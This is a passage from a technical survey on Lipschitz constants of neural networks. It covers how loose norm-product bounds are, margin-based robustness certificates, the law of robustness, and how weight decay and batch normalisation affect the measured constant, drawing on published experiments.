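Scaman and Virmaux's experiments with two-dimensional inputs show most clearly how loose the bound is, because the grid search comes close to the true constant. Each hidden layer had 20 units.

| Layers | Frobenius product | Spectral product | SeqLip | Grid search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 648 | 33.0 | 21.5 | 6.6 |
| 5 | 4,283 | 134 | 72.9 | 7.1 |
| 7 | 22,341 | 295 | 130 | 6.5 |
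| 10 | 7,343,800 | 19,248 | 2,463 | 17.1 |

The spectral product is about 5 times the grid value with four layers and about 1,100 times with ten. The product of Frobenius norms, which is closer to what weight decay penalises, is more than 400,000 times too high in the deepest network. Between four and seven layers, the spectral product rises ninefold while the constant hardly changes, so judging these networks by their norms would lead to the wrong conclusion about which is more sensitive.

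A ten-layer convolutional network on MNIST had a spectral product of 4.5 million and a lower bound of 108, a ratio of about 42,000, although the lower bound came from simulated annealing and is probably too low. For AlexNet, the spectral product was 36 million, and SeqLip reduced it only to 5.5 million. (The figure of 793,000 computed from the norms of Szegedy and colleagues is for a different set of trained weights.) Scaman and Virmaux thought the true constant was probably well below these values but left the question open because they had nothing to compare them with.

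Kuang and colleagues cite gaps in earlier papers that range from a factor of 100 (Zhang and colleagues, 2018) to more than 10²⁰ (the original LipSDP paper). Such a wide range is plausible if slack multiplies from layer to layer. In the table above, the ratio of the spectral product to the grid value grows by an average factor of about 2.5 per layer, and at that rate it would reach 10²⁰ after a little over 50 layers.

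### What happens when training penalises the bound

All these gaps come from networks whose training did not directly limit the norm product. In the earlier version of their paper, Kuang and colleagues added the product to the loss, with a weight of 0.01. They trained networks with two hidden layers of 128 units to classify MNIST digits. Instead of applying a ReLU, they replaced each hidden value z with the pair cos z and sin z. The two never flatten out at the same point, so no unit can die, and the weights can replace the biases. After training, the upper bound was 5.66 and the largest sensitivity they could find was 5.15, so they knew the true constant to within about 10%. Test accuracy was 98.6%. With ordinary ReLUs, the bound was 6.37, the largest sensitivity found was 5.88 and accuracy was 98.25%, so the result does not depend on the unusual activation.

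Their explanation is that a network with more parameters than it needs can represent nearly the same function in many ways, some with a much smaller norm product than others. Penalising the product steers training towards those with smaller products. They note that Leino and colleagues (2021) had already seen a norm-product bound become tight when training favoured a small product. The effect was weaker in other norms. With absolute-value activations and ℓ∞ distances, the penalty cut the ratio of upper to lower bound from 83 to 3.4.

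The revised paper set a limit on the norm product in advance, at ten values between 10 and 100, and compared the results with four network designs based on semidefinite arguments. One of these, Sandwich, can represent exactly the networks that satisfy LipSDP's condition for a given limit. At the three loosest limits, ReLU networks trained with the simple product reached a lower training loss than Sandwich. At the tightest limit their loss was 7.5 times as high as Sandwich's, so the remaining slack in the product bound still made ReLU networks fit the training data less well there. With the cosine and sine activation, the simple product gave the lowest loss at seven of the ten limits. Test accuracy was between 98% and 99% for every method at every limit.

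Kuang and colleagues also tested a Frobenius penalty, which resembles ordinary weight decay, and one that adds up the layers' spectral norms instead of multiplying them. All three rows use the cosine and sine activation:

| Penalty on | Upper bound | Lower bound | Ratio | Test accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product of spectral norms | 5.66 | 5.15 | 1.10 | 98.6% |
| Spectral norms, added up | 11.19 | 9.21 | 1.22 | 98.5% |
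| Frobenius norms | 35.97 | 18.10 | 1.99 | 98.4% |

The Frobenius penalty appears to have made the network less sensitive, since the lower bound on its Lipschitz constant was about a quarter of that for an unpenalised network. The weight-norm bound was also at most twice the true constant, a far smaller gap than in the deeper networks above. But both bounds remained several times higher than with the product penalty. The strengths of the penalties were not matched, so a stronger Frobenius penalty might have brought them closer.

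The looser bound certifies far fewer images, even though the two networks have similar accuracy under attack. At ε = 0.25 in ℓ₂, on normalised pixels, a PGD attack produced errors on 3.4% of test images for the network with the Frobenius penalty and 2.6% for the one with the product penalty. The weight-norm bound certified only 0.5% of images for the Frobenius network and about 92% for the product network.

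These networks are small, the task is easy, and looseness can accumulate across only two hidden layers. Newhouse and colleagues' transformer has a bound of 10²⁶⁴, which suggests that controlling the weights does not automatically produce a useful bound at larger scale. However, they capped the norm of each matrix separately rather than penalising the bound as a whole, so such a penalty might still tighten the bound in a large model.

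## Does a small Lipschitz constant make a classifier robust?

A Lipschitz constant limits how much the scores can change for a given change in the input, but the prediction changes only if another class's score exceeds the correct class's score. Robustness therefore also depends on the margin, the difference between the correct class's score and the highest other score.

### From the constant to a safe radius

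Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, combined the two quantities into a certificate. Let the vector of scores have ℓ₂ constant L, and let M be the margin at an input x. A change δ moves the score vector by at most L‖δ‖. If it lowers the correct score by a and raises a rival's score by b, then

a² + b² ≤ L² · ‖δ‖²

and the margin over that rival shrinks by a + b. For a fixed value of a² + b², this sum is largest when a = b, where it equals √2 · √(a² + b²). The margin therefore shrinks by at most √2 · L · ‖δ‖, and no change shorter than

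M / (√2 · L)

can alter the prediction.

With a margin of 4 and L = 10, the radius is 4/(10√2), or about 0.28. A change of that length can move the score vector by up to 2.83, which is just enough to lower the correct score by 2 and raise the rival's by 2. If a classifier chooses between two classes by the sign of a single score f, the factor √2 disappears and the radius is |f(x)|/L.

Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a sharper version that treats the last layer separately. Only the difference between two classes' scores determines their order, and the last hidden layer affects it through the difference between their rows of weights. Suppose the rows are (3, 1) and (3, −1). The matrix they form has spectral norm 4.24, so the general formula lets the margin change by up to √2 · 4.24 = 6 for every unit the hidden layer moves. But the rows differ by (0, 2), so the margin can change by at most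 2 per unit, and the safe radius is three times as large. The general formula gives a smaller radius because it includes changes that both scores share, which can't affect their order.

### Rescaling the scores

Halving every score in the example reduces L from 10 to 5 and the margin from 4 to 2. The radius is then 2/(√2 · 5), which is still 0.28. The predictions stay the same for every input, because halving all scores doesn't change which one is highest. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2022) points out that dividing any network's scores by its Lipschitz constant gives a network with constant 1, the same accuracy and the same robustness to attack. Robustness therefore depends on the ratio of margin to constant and can't be judged from a small constant alone.

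Shrinking the weights can lower a network's Lipschitz constant without making it more robust. If every weight in a 20-layer ReLU network without biases shrinks by 10%, each layer multiplies the scores by another factor of 0.9, so they fall to 0.9²⁰, or about 12%, of their original size. The norm-product bound, the true Lipschitz constant and all the margins also fall to 12%, but the network makes the same predictions as before and the same attacks fool it. The same holds for a network with biases if the biases of layer k are multiplied by 0.9ᵏ. If only the weights shrink, the biases gain relative influence, and the predictions can change for better or worse.

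Rescaling changes the training loss even though it doesn't change the predictions. Béthune and colleagues illustrate this with a one-dimensional problem that has two training inputs, −1 and 1, each labelled with its own value. The score f(x) = wx classifies both correctly for any positive w, and both are always at distance 1 from the boundary. Yet the usual log-loss is log(1 + e^(−w)), which is 0.31 for w = 1 and 0.007 for w = 5, so training keeps increasing w. They prove that the Lipschitz constant of any unconstrained network grows without limit as its log-loss approaches zero. In their experiment on MNIST, the spectral norm of the weights grew fivefold over 25 passes through the data while validation accuracy stayed at about 99%. In the two-input example, an L2 penalty would keep w finite, which would lower the Lipschitz constant without moving the boundary.

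The inequality of Cisse and colleagues, which limits how much an attacker can raise the average loss, has the same problem. If all the scores of a ten-class network shrink towards zero, so does the Lipschitz constant, and the inequality correctly implies that an attack hardly raises the loss. But the loss without an attack is then close to log 10 (about 2.30), the loss of a uniform guess, and an attack still causes as many errors as before.

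von Berg, Fono and colleagues (2026), in *The Price of Robustness*, conclude from this kind of rescaling that the constant of the score function is not informative about a classifier. They use the distance from an input to the decision boundary instead, which doesn't depend on the scale of the scores.

### Converting between norms

The certificate above is for ℓ₂ changes, but many attacks on image classifiers are limited in ℓ∞. On CIFAR-10 a common budget is 8/255, or about 0.031 per input. An image has 32 × 32 pixels with three colour values each, which makes 3,072 inputs. If all of them change by the full amount, the ℓ₂ length of the change is

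(8/255) · √3072 ≈ 1.74

An ℓ₂ certificate that covers every such attack therefore needs a margin of √2 · 1.74 · L, or about 2.46 L. For an ℓ₂ budget of 0.28, a margin of 0.4 L would be enough.

Converting a certified ℓ₂ radius to an ℓ∞ radius means dividing it by the square root of the number of inputs. The networks that Tsuzuku and colleagues trained to have large certified radii had a median ℓ₂ radius of 1.02 on MNIST, which guarantees a radius of only 0.036 in ℓ∞. Tsuzuku and colleagues report that a method by Kolter and Wong, designed for ℓ∞, certified a radius of 0.1 for more than 94% of examples on the same architecture, but needed much more computation.

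The accuracy of the conversion depends on the function. It is exact for the sum of all inputs. But a function that reads a single input has constant 1 in both norms, so multiplying its ℓ₂ constant by √3072 gives a value 55 times too high for ℓ∞. Measuring the input in ℓ∞ from the start avoids this problem. Luo and colleagues define Lipschitz constants for any pair of input and output norms, which they consider useful for certificates. For example, if an ℓ∞ change of size ε moves each score by at most Kε, it cannot change a prediction whose margin is above 2Kε.

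### Global and local constants

The certificate also works with a local constant, as long as the radius it gives does not extend beyond the region where that constant holds. Since a local constant is never larger than the global one, a small global constant is sufficient for robustness if the margins are large. It is not necessary, however, and lowering it doesn't always lower the local constants as step 3 assumes. In the earlier toy network

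f(x) = max(0, x) + 9 · max(0, x − 10)

replacing the 9 with 4 halves the global constant from 10 to 5. On the interval from 3 to 7, the slope is 1 both before and after.

Liang and Huang prove a much stronger statement. If inputs from different classes are always more than 2ε apart, a neural network can have 100% robust accuracy against attacks of size ε and still have an arbitrarily large global Lipschitz constant. The result doesn't rely on rescaling the network's output, because they number the classes and require the output to be within 0.5 of the correct number, which fixes the scale.

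The steep part of a network's function can lie between the classes, away from the data, as a one-dimensional example shows. Suppose the inputs of class 0 lie between 0 and 1 and those of class 1 between 3 and 4. A network can output 0 up to 1.9995, climb to 1 by 2.0005 and stay there. Its slope reaches 1,000, but no change shorter than 0.99 alters the output for any input from either class. The output for these inputs is 0.5 away from the threshold, so a certificate based on the global Lipschitz constant guarantees a radius of only 0.5/1,000 = 0.0005.

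Even a local constant can be pessimistic, because it does not account for direction. If f has slope 1 up to x = 1 and slope 1,000 beyond, its score at x = 1.5 is 501, and the local constant certifies a radius of about 0.5. The boundary at x = 0 is three times as far away, because the steep part only raises the score as x moves away from the boundary.

How much these differences matter in a trained network is an empirical question. Tsuzuku and colleagues broke down the gap between the certified radius and the smallest successful attack they could find, for two networks trained on MNIST:

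| Source of the gap | Ordinary network | Network trained for large certificates |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-by-layer bound instead of global constant | 39.9 | 1.42 |
| Global instead of local constant | 1.13 | 1.02 |
| Certificate from local constant instead of smallest attack found | 1.82 | 1.15 |

For the ordinary network, the three factors multiply to about 82. The median certified radius was 0.012, while the median successful attack had length 0.97. Nearly all of this gap came from the looseness of the layer-by-layer bound, and using local constants would have gained only 13%. But the global and local constants were both estimated from the largest gradients found, which may miss steep regions far from the data, so the true difference between them could be larger.

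### Separated classes and measured local constants

Yang and colleagues (2020) asked whether a classifier could be both accurate and robust if its scores changed slowly near the data. *Adversarial Robustness Through Local Lipschitzness*, UCSD ML's blog post about their paper, states the main theorem for two classes. If inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, there is a function with local Lipschitz constant 1/r whose sign classifies every input correctly, even after a change of size r.

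The proof uses a version of the nearest-neighbour rule. Let A and B be the sets of all inputs in the two classes, and take

f(x) = (distance from x to B − distance from x to A) / (2r)

An input in A has distance 0 to A and at least 2r to B, so its score is at least 1. After a change shorter than r, it is still closer to A than to B, so its score stays positive. Each distance changes by at most as much as the input moves, so their difference changes by at most twice as much. The score is this difference divided by 2r, so its global Lipschitz constant is at most 1/r. Computing the score requires knowing where all possible inputs of each class lie, including those outside the training set. Liang and Huang make this point when they contrast the result with their own, which shows that a neural network can achieve full robust accuracy.

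The separation condition appears to hold for common image datasets. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels were at least 0.21 apart in ℓ∞. By the theorem, a classifier can then be perfectly robust to perturbations of up to 0.105, more than three times the usual limit of 0.031. New images could still lie closer to the other classes than the training images do.

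They also compared training methods on CIFAR-10 and Restricted ImageNet, a subset of the ImageNet photographs. For each test image, they searched the ball around it for the largest ratio of output change to ℓ∞ input change, then averaged the results. One of the methods, TRADES, adds a penalty of strength β to the ordinary loss for differences between the network's outputs on an image and on a perturbed copy.

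| Training method | CIFAR-10: local constant | CIFAR-10: accuracy under attack | Restricted ImageNet: local constant | Restricted ImageNet: accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 425.7 | 0.0% | 32,229 | 7.9% |
| Gradient regularisation | 28.5 | 21.3% | 887 | 62.1% |
| Local linear regularisation | 94.7 | 22.1% | 4,796 | 52.7% |
| Adversarial training | 26.2 | 43.5% | 288 | 82.3% |
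| TRADES, β = 1 | 28.0 | 43.7% | 2,145 | 79.9% |
| TRADES, β = 3 | 22.4 | 46.6% | 397 | 82.3% |
| TRADES, β = 6 | 13.1 | 48.6% | 201 | 82.1% |

The ordinary networks have by far the largest constants and the lowest accuracy under attack, which fits step 4 of the argument. But networks with similar constants can differ greatly in robustness. On CIFAR-10, gradient regularisation and TRADES with β = 1 both give a constant of about 28, but the TRADES network has twice the accuracy under attack. Conversely, on Restricted ImageNet, TRADES with β = 1 has a constant more than seven times that of adversarial training and only slightly lower accuracy. UCSD ML also reports diminishing returns from lowering the constant, with the network underfitting beyond some point.

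These averages are not divided by the margins, so some of the differences may only reflect the scale of the outputs. The most robust networks came from methods that train on perturbed images. Their small local constants could result from learning to resist attacks, so the correlation doesn't show that lowering the constant by other means, such as weight decay, would also make a network more robust.

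### Does a small constant cost accuracy?

If a robust classifier needs a high ratio of margin to constant, limiting the constant might leave a network unable to separate the classes at all. In *Limitations of the Lipschitz Constant as a Defense Against Adversarial Examples*, Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) argued that Lipschitz-based methods are limited in what they can represent, which may keep them from performing well on harder problems. Liang and Huang give the simple example of 1/x, which has a slope of up to 4 in magnitude between 0.5 and 1, so no function with constant 1 can fit it well there.

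Béthune and colleagues accept this for regression, where the output has to match a particular value, but reject it for classification. A two-class classifier only needs the right sign, and the signed distance to the decision boundary provides it, since it is positive on one side and negative on the other. This function has a Lipschitz constant of 1 however complicated the boundary is, and its certificate |f(x)| is exact because it equals the true distance to the boundary. They trained networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 to reproduce a nearly fractal boundary, and to reach 99.96% training accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of photographs in 100 classes, with randomly assigned labels.

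Part of the disagreement concerns how a network keeps its constant low. The earlier ReLU network for |x| had two layers of norm √2. Scaling both down to norm 1 makes the network compute |x|/2. A classifier that tests whether |x| is greater than 1 can compare this output with 1/2 and make the same predictions, but its certificates are half as large as they could be. Béthune and colleagues note such problems in ReLU networks with constrained layers and instead use an activation called GroupSort2, which sorts its inputs in pairs. Applied to (x, −x), it puts |x| in one position and −|x| in the other, so a network with two layers of norm 1 can compute |x| exactly.

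They attribute much of the low accuracy of earlier Lipschitz networks to the loss function. For a label y of 1 or −1, they use the log-loss

log(1 + e^(−τ · y · f(x)))

where τ is a setting they call the temperature. Here a higher temperature multiplies the scores by a larger number. With a constant of 1 and the usual τ = 1, the two-input example from before can't get below a loss of 0.31, although f(x) = x classifies both inputs correctly. With τ = 10, the same function has a loss of 0.00005. Since τ and f appear only as a product, raising τ from 1 to 10 is equivalent to allowing a constant of 10.

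A low temperature favours large average certificates over accuracy. As τ approaches zero, minimising the loss becomes equivalent to maximising the average of y · f(x). Misclassified inputs lower this average, but large scores on correctly classified inputs can outweigh them. If the two classes are equally common, adding the same number to every score leaves the average unchanged, so a classifier that maximises it may assign every input to the same class. Béthune and colleagues prove that for some two-class problems with no overlap between the classes, every classifier that maximises this average is wrong almost half the time. A high temperature makes the network fit the training labels more closely but also makes overfitting more likely.

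On CIFAR-10, a small convolutional network with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and a well-chosen loss setting reached 88.2% validation accuracy. The ordinary network of Yang and colleagues reached 93.8% on the test images, though with a different architecture. Limiting the constant doesn't restrict which boundaries a classifier can represent, but when Béthune and colleagues varied the loss settings for a fixed architecture, higher accuracy came with lower robustness.

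They also prove that, for networks with a fixed Lipschitz constant, the training loss approaches the test loss as the number of training examples grows, though this may take an enormous amount of data. If the classifier abstains wherever its score is below a margin m, it has a finite VC dimension, a standard measure of how many examples learning requires. But for inputs in a ball of radius 1 and m = 0.5, they show that the VC dimension is at least 2 raised to the number of input dimensions, which for CIFAR-10 is about 10⁹²⁵.

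### The law of robustness

With a limited amount of noisy data, the number of parameters sets a minimum for the Lipschitz constant. Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, proved this for a broad class of models. Let n be the number of training examples, d the number of inputs to the model and p the number of its parameters. They make three main assumptions:

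- The model's output varies smoothly with its parameters, and the parameters are not extremely large.
- The inputs satisfy isoperimetry, which means that any function with a moderate Lipschitz constant takes values close to its average on almost all inputs. This holds for uniformly distributed points on a high-dimensional sphere, for example, and the theorem also allows mixtures of such distributions.
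- The labels contain noise that the inputs cannot predict.

If a model then fits the training data more closely than the noise level, with high probability its ℓ₂ constant is at least of the order of

√(nd/p)

leaving out logarithmic factors and the dependence on the noise. For a dataset the size of MNIST, with n = 60,000 and d = 784, a model with as many parameters as examples would have a minimum of about 28. Reducing this to 1 would take 47 million parameters.

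The proof starts with a single function with Lipschitz constant L and labels chosen at random from 1 and −1. The function is nearly constant on most inputs, so either the set where it equals 1 or the set where it equals −1 has probability at most about e^(−d/L²). The chance that it fits all n labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p essentially different functions, so one of them is likely to fit only if p is at least nd/L², which gives the formula.

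Rescaling the output can't avoid this law, because the output has to match the labels in squared error. But the law concerns the global Lipschitz constant, which depends on the steepest point anywhere. Bubeck and Sellke note that a model can fit the data with an exponentially small average squared gradient, so the law doesn't imply that a typical input lies in a steep region.

They compared the formula with the experiments of Mądry and colleagues on MNIST, but called the comparison highly speculative. In those experiments, robust accuracy jumped from about 10% to 90% at roughly 200,000 parameters and reached about 95% at 3 million. MNIST images have 784 pixels but vary in far fewer independent ways, and for an effective dimension between 15 and 150 the law suggests 1 to 10 million parameters. By the same reasoning, a robust ImageNet classifier would need 10 to 100 billion parameters, while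 the networks then trained for robustness on ImageNet had at most about a billion. However, the experiments measured robustness to ℓ∞ attacks on test images, and the law relates the ℓ₂ constant to the error on training data.

The minimum Lipschitz constant still applies to networks with small weights. For deep networks whose norm-product bound is at most B, it is of the order of √(nd / (p · log B)). Lowering B from a million to a thousand therefore raises the minimum by a factor of √2, because the model can represent fewer functions. However, the law applies only to models that fit the noise. Bubeck and Sellke suggest stopping training before the model does so, and a weight penalty strong enough to prevent it from fitting the noise would also avoid the law.

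Later papers have relaxed the law's assumptions. Bubeck and Sellke had shown that it fails for three-layer networks if the weights can be arbitrarily large. Shmalo's preprint *A Law of Robustness for Two-Layer Neural Networks with Arbitrary Weights* (2026) proves that it holds, up to a logarithmic factor, for two-layer ReLU networks with weights of any size. Such a network has a kink wherever a hidden unit switches on, and kinks in different places can't cancel each other. If the network's Lipschitz constant is L, the slope can jump by at most 2L at any kink, which limits the network even if its individual weights are huge. Shmalo also reports that *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (Wu, Huang and Zhang, 2022) extended the law to other input distributions while keeping the limit on the parameters.

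von Berg and colleagues proved a version for classifiers that replaces the Lipschitz constant with the average distance from an input to the decision boundary. It counts classification errors directly, so the scale of the scores plays no role, and the average describes typical inputs instead of the steepest point. If a classifier's training error is lower than the best true error rate in its class of models, this distance is at most of the order of √(p/(nd)), provided p is at least n and d is large. With about as many parameters as examples, the boundary is therefore within a distance of order 1/√d on average, for inputs scaled to a size of about 1. In their experiments on MNIST and CIFAR-10, wider networks had a larger average distance to the boundary. This distance also correlated with test accuracy, while measures based on weight norms were largely uninformative.

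## Does weight decay lower the Lipschitz constant in practice?

When researchers trained the same network with several strengths of weight decay, its measured Lipschitz constant fell as the decay became stronger. The evidence is limited, coming mainly from one sweep on CIFAR-10 and one on MNIST. The CIFAR-10 network also contains batch normalisation, which cancels any change in the scale of the weights before it, so the four-step argument as it stands can't explain the fall in that network.

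### How the constant grows during training

Khromov and Singh (2023), in *Some Fundamental Aspects about Lipschitz Continuity of Neural Networks*, computed lower and upper bounds on the Lipschitz constants of ordinary networks. Their lower bound is the largest spectral norm of the Jacobian at any training input, and their upper bound is the norm product. They trained ReLU networks with one hidden layer, without weight decay, on MNIST1D, a variant of MNIST in which each input is a list of 40 numbers. With 256 hidden units, the lower bound grew 63-fold during training and the upper bound 66-fold. With 65,536 units, the lower bound grew 40-fold and the upper bound 10-fold.

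Béthune and colleagues' result predicts some of this growth, because the log-loss keeps falling as the scores get larger. But Khromov and Singh saw similar growth with a squared-error loss, which gives every score a fixed target, so the networks apparently also had to become steeper to fit the labels. Weight decay can limit either kind of growth, but limiting the overall scale of the scores doesn't change the predictions.

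The lower bound could miss steep regions between the training inputs, so they checked it at other points. For the MNIST1D network, they added the test inputs and a million mixtures of pairs of inputs, and the new estimate stayed much closer to the original lower bound than to the upper bound. In a problem with two input dimensions, the lower bound was 136 using the 45 training points and 144 using a grid of a million points, while the norm product was 389. For ResNet18, a residual network trained on ImageNet, they averaged pairs of the 1,000 images with the largest Jacobian norms, which raised the typical norms by less than a factor of two. These results suggest that the lower bound is a fair estimate of the constant near the data. It isn't always reliable, however, as Scaman and Virmaux's ten-layer network showed.

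The upper bound is of little use for large networks. For ResNet50, a deeper network of the same family, it was around 10²⁷ before training, and the gap between the two bounds reached about 40 orders of magnitude. Khromov and Singh trained this network with a weight decay of 0.0001, and both bounds still rose. The power laws they fitted imply that over the last 30 of 90 epochs (passes through the data) the upper bound grew about 19-fold and the lower bound by 22%. They didn't train the same network without decay, so how much growth the decay prevented, if any, is unknown.

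### Two sweeps of decay strength

In the CIFAR-10 sweep, Khromov and Singh trained ResNet20, a small residual network with batch normalisation, for 500 epochs at each of eight decay strengths: 0, 0.0001, 0.0002, 0.0003, 0.0004, 0.0005, 0.001 and 0.0025. The lower bound on the Lipschitz constant fell as the decay increased, with slight noise. They plot this trend but don't quantify it.

The lower bound depends only on the training image where the network is steepest. In the ResNets they examined on CIFAR-10, the distribution of Jacobian norms has a long upper tail, so the network is fairly smooth around most images and much steeper around a few. The maximum norm can therefore fall without the norm at a typical image falling. They also don't report margins for the sweep, so we can't tell whether the constant fell by more than the scores did.

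Width and the choice of optimiser also have large effects on the constant. In convolutional networks that Khromov and Singh trained on CIFAR-10, the lower bound rose from 148 with 5 channels in the first layer to 756 with 10, then fell to 106 with 40. The peak is near the point where the network has as many parameters as training examples. Their networks trained on MNIST1D had much larger constants with Adam than with SGD, even at the end of training. We can therefore infer little about two networks' constants from a difference in their weight decay if their widths or optimisers also differ.

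Abuduweili and Liu (2024), in *Estimating Neural Network Robustness via Lipschitz Constant and Architecture Sensitivity*, give numbers for fully connected networks on MNIST, without normalisation:

| Decay strength | Accuracy | Certified accuracy | Lipschitz constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 96.5% | 58.3% | 102.6 |
| 0.0001 | 96.4% | 59.4% | 100.9 |
| 0.001 | 96.2% | 67.5% | 87.0 |
| 0.01 | 94.0% | 84.1% | 40.1 |

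The first row matches their network with four layers of weights and 128 units per hidden layer. A weight decay of 0.0001, the value Khromov and Singh used for ResNet50, lowered the constant by less than 2%. That drop could be noise, since the table doesn't include the spread across runs. The strongest decay lowered the constant by 61% and accuracy by 2.5 percentage points.

The paper doesn't specify how the constants in this table were obtained. For untrained networks, it uses bound propagation, which tracks the range of values each part of the Jacobian can take. It also derives a formula that estimates the constant from the variance of the weights. If the constants in the table came from that formula, they would fall automatically whenever the weights shrank.

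### Does the certificate follow from the constant?

If Abuduweili and Liu had certified images by comparing the margin with the constant, a smaller constant would raise certified accuracy by construction, as long as the margins held up. They used a different method, interval bound propagation, with changes of ℓ₂ length up to 1. This method keeps a lower and an upper limit for every unit. If the inputs of a unit can vary by r₁, r₂, … around their central values, its weighted sum can vary by

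|w₁| · r₁ + |w₂| · r₂ + …

and the calculation continues in this way up to the scores. It certifies an image if the lowest possible score of the correct class is still above the highest possible score of every other class. The Lipschitz constant doesn't appear anywhere.

The two columns are not independent, however, because smaller weights both narrow the intervals and lower the norm-product bound. Shrinking all the weights uniformly can't account for the rise in certified accuracy, since in a network without biases it would reduce the intervals and the margins by the same factor. But the networks could have become easier to certify without becoming much more robust, as happened when Kuang and colleagues replaced a Frobenius penalty with one on the norm product.

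The certified accuracies are also surprisingly high. In Tsuzuku and colleagues' ordinary MNIST network, successful attacks had a median length of 0.97, so no valid method could have certified much more than half the images at a radius of 1. The discrepancy may come from the scale of the pixels, since a change of length 1 after the usual MNIST normalisation is only about 0.31 on the original scale from 0 to 1.

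Other results from the same paper show that the constant alone doesn't determine certified accuracy. When Abuduweili and Liu started the four-layer network from smaller random weights, without changing the decay, its constant after training was 99.7 and its certified accuracy was 72.0%. The network with a decay of 0.001 had a lower constant, 87.0, but also a lower certified accuracy, 67.5%. A two-layer network of the same width, with a constant of 76.0, reached 86.4%, a higher certified accuracy than the four-layer network with the strongest decay, whose constant was 40.1. Abuduweili and Liu acknowledge that robustness also depends on the margins, which they left for future work.

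### Why batch normalisation cancels the scale of the weights

Batch normalisation standardises each unit separately. Suppose a unit computes z = w · x. During training, the layer subtracts the mean μ of z over the current batch and divides by its standard deviation σ. It then applies a learned scale γ and a learned shift β:

γ · (z − μ)/σ + β

If the weights w are multiplied by a positive number c, then z, μ and σ are all multiplied by c as well, and c cancels. For example, if z is 1 for one image and 3 for another, the mean is 2 and the standard deviation 1, so the standardised values are −1 and 1. With weights ten times as large, z is 10 and 30, and the standardised values are again −1 and 1. (Implementations add a small constant to σ² to avoid dividing by zero, so the cancellation is not quite exact when σ is tiny.)

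Shrinking these weights therefore leaves the function, its Lipschitz constant and its margins unchanged. It does change how training proceeds. Because the loss is the same for w and cw, its gradient has no component along w, and the gradient at cw is 1/c times as long as the gradient at w. A gradient step thus turns w without shortening it. If G is the gradient's length when w has length 1, a step with learning rate α turns w by roughly

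αG / ‖w‖²

radians. The ratio α/‖w‖² is called the effective learning rate. Halving the weights has the same effect on the direction of w as quadrupling the learning rate. Twan van Laarhoven made this argument in 2017 and concluded that, with normalisation, an L2 penalty acts through the effective learning rate.

The size of this effect is easy to work out for plain SGD. Without decay, every step at right angles to w makes it slightly longer, so the turns get smaller and smaller. With an L2 penalty of strength λ′, the weights settle where shrinking and lengthening balance:

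2αλ′ · ‖w‖² = α²G² / ‖w‖²

Solving for ‖w‖² and substituting it into the formula for the turn gives √(2αλ′) radians per step. For α = 0.1 and λ′ = 0.0005, this is 0.01 radians, or about half a degree. Quadrupling the penalty doubles the turn. The penalty thus determines how fast the weights change direction. This may lead training to a different function, but the formula doesn't imply that the new function is less steep.

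### Batch normalisation in the norm-product bound

At test time, the prediction for one image should not depend on which other images are in the batch. The network therefore replaces μ and σ with running averages from training. Each unit is then multiplied by the fixed number γ/σ and shifted by a constant. The Lipschitz constant of the layer is the largest |γ|/σ among its units, and Khromov and Singh include this as a separate factor in the norm product. A weight matrix W followed by batch normalisation contributes

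‖W‖₂ · max |γᵢ|/σᵢ

to the bound. If W has spectral norm 2 and every unit has γ = 1 and σ = 0.5, the contribution is 2 · 2 = 4. Halving W halves every σ once the running averages have caught up, and the contribution is 1 · 4 = 4. A product of the weight matrices' spectral norms alone would fall by half, although the network's function is the same.

Bounding the two layers separately can also overestimate their combined Lipschitz constant. Suppose two units each read their own input of standard deviation 1, the first with weight 1 and the second with weight 0.01, and both have γ = 1. Their outputs have standard deviations 1 and 0.01, so normalisation restores both inputs to their original scale and the combined constant is 1. But W has spectral norm 1 and the largest 1/σ is 100, so multiplying them gives a bound of 100. Weight decay that shrank only the second unit's weight would raise this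 bound without changing the function.

### Why did the constant still fall in ResNet20?

ResNet20 has several parameters whose scale does matter. Its last layer is an ordinary linear layer with no normalisation after it, so shrinking its weights scales down all the scores and the Lipschitz constant in proportion. If weight decay had lowered the constant only in this way, it would not have changed any prediction.

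Weight decay can also affect the function through the scales γ, because many training programs apply it to all parameters. In a residual block, the γ of the last normalisation layer determines how strongly the branch contributes relative to the skip connection. Reducing it brings the block closer to the identity, which can make the function less steep. The γ of an earlier layer in the branch has less influence, because the next normalisation layer cancels any common change of scale.

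A third possibility is that weight decay raises the effective learning rate. Stronger decay makes the weights change direction more at each step, so the randomness of SGD has more influence, and training may end at a function that is less steep or fits the training labels less closely.

Khromov and Singh didn't test any of these explanations. They expected the constant to fall with stronger regularisation and report that it did. Applying decay only to the last layer, or comparing the constant with the margins, would test the first explanation. Exempting γ from decay would test the second. Training without decay, but raising the learning rate so that the weights rotate as fast as they do with decay, would test the third.

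Two of their other experiments show that the constant can fall without a stronger penalty on the weights. When they kept weight decay at 0.0001 and increased dropout, which randomly switches off units during training, the lower bound for ResNet20 also fell. In a ReLU network on MNIST1D, adding the lower bound to the training loss reduced the test loss but hardly changed the norm-product bound.

### Exponential growth with weight norms of 1

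Normalisation can also make the Lipschitz constant very large when the weights are small. Soleymani, Daneshmand and colleagues (2026), in *On Lipschitz Explosion in Deep Neural Networks with Normalization*, prove that the constant can grow exponentially with depth even if every weight matrix has spectral norm 1.

They write a batch as a matrix X, with one row per input and one column per feature. Each layer multiplies X by a weight matrix and then divides every column by its Euclidean length. To rule out other causes of growth, they leave out the activation function, and for simplicity they also leave out the subtraction of the mean. Their appendices extend the result to ReLU networks and to normalisation that subtracts the mean. The theorem concerns orthogonal weight matrices, which rotate or reflect vectors without changing their length. For every depth m, there are orthogonal matrices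 W₁, …, W_m for which the network's constant is at least

C · e^(cm)

where C and c are positive numbers that don't depend on m. The inputs in the proof have a Frobenius norm of at least 1, so the growth doesn't come from scaling up inputs close to zero.

The proof compares two input batches that are exponentially close. The first has linearly dependent columns. Neither multiplying by a weight matrix nor rescaling columns can make them independent, so this batch stays rank-deficient through the whole network. The second batch has full rank, and with suitable weights, the layers gradually pull its columns apart until its smallest singular value is no longer small. That singular value is the distance to the nearest rank-deficient matrix, so the two outputs must be at least that far apart.

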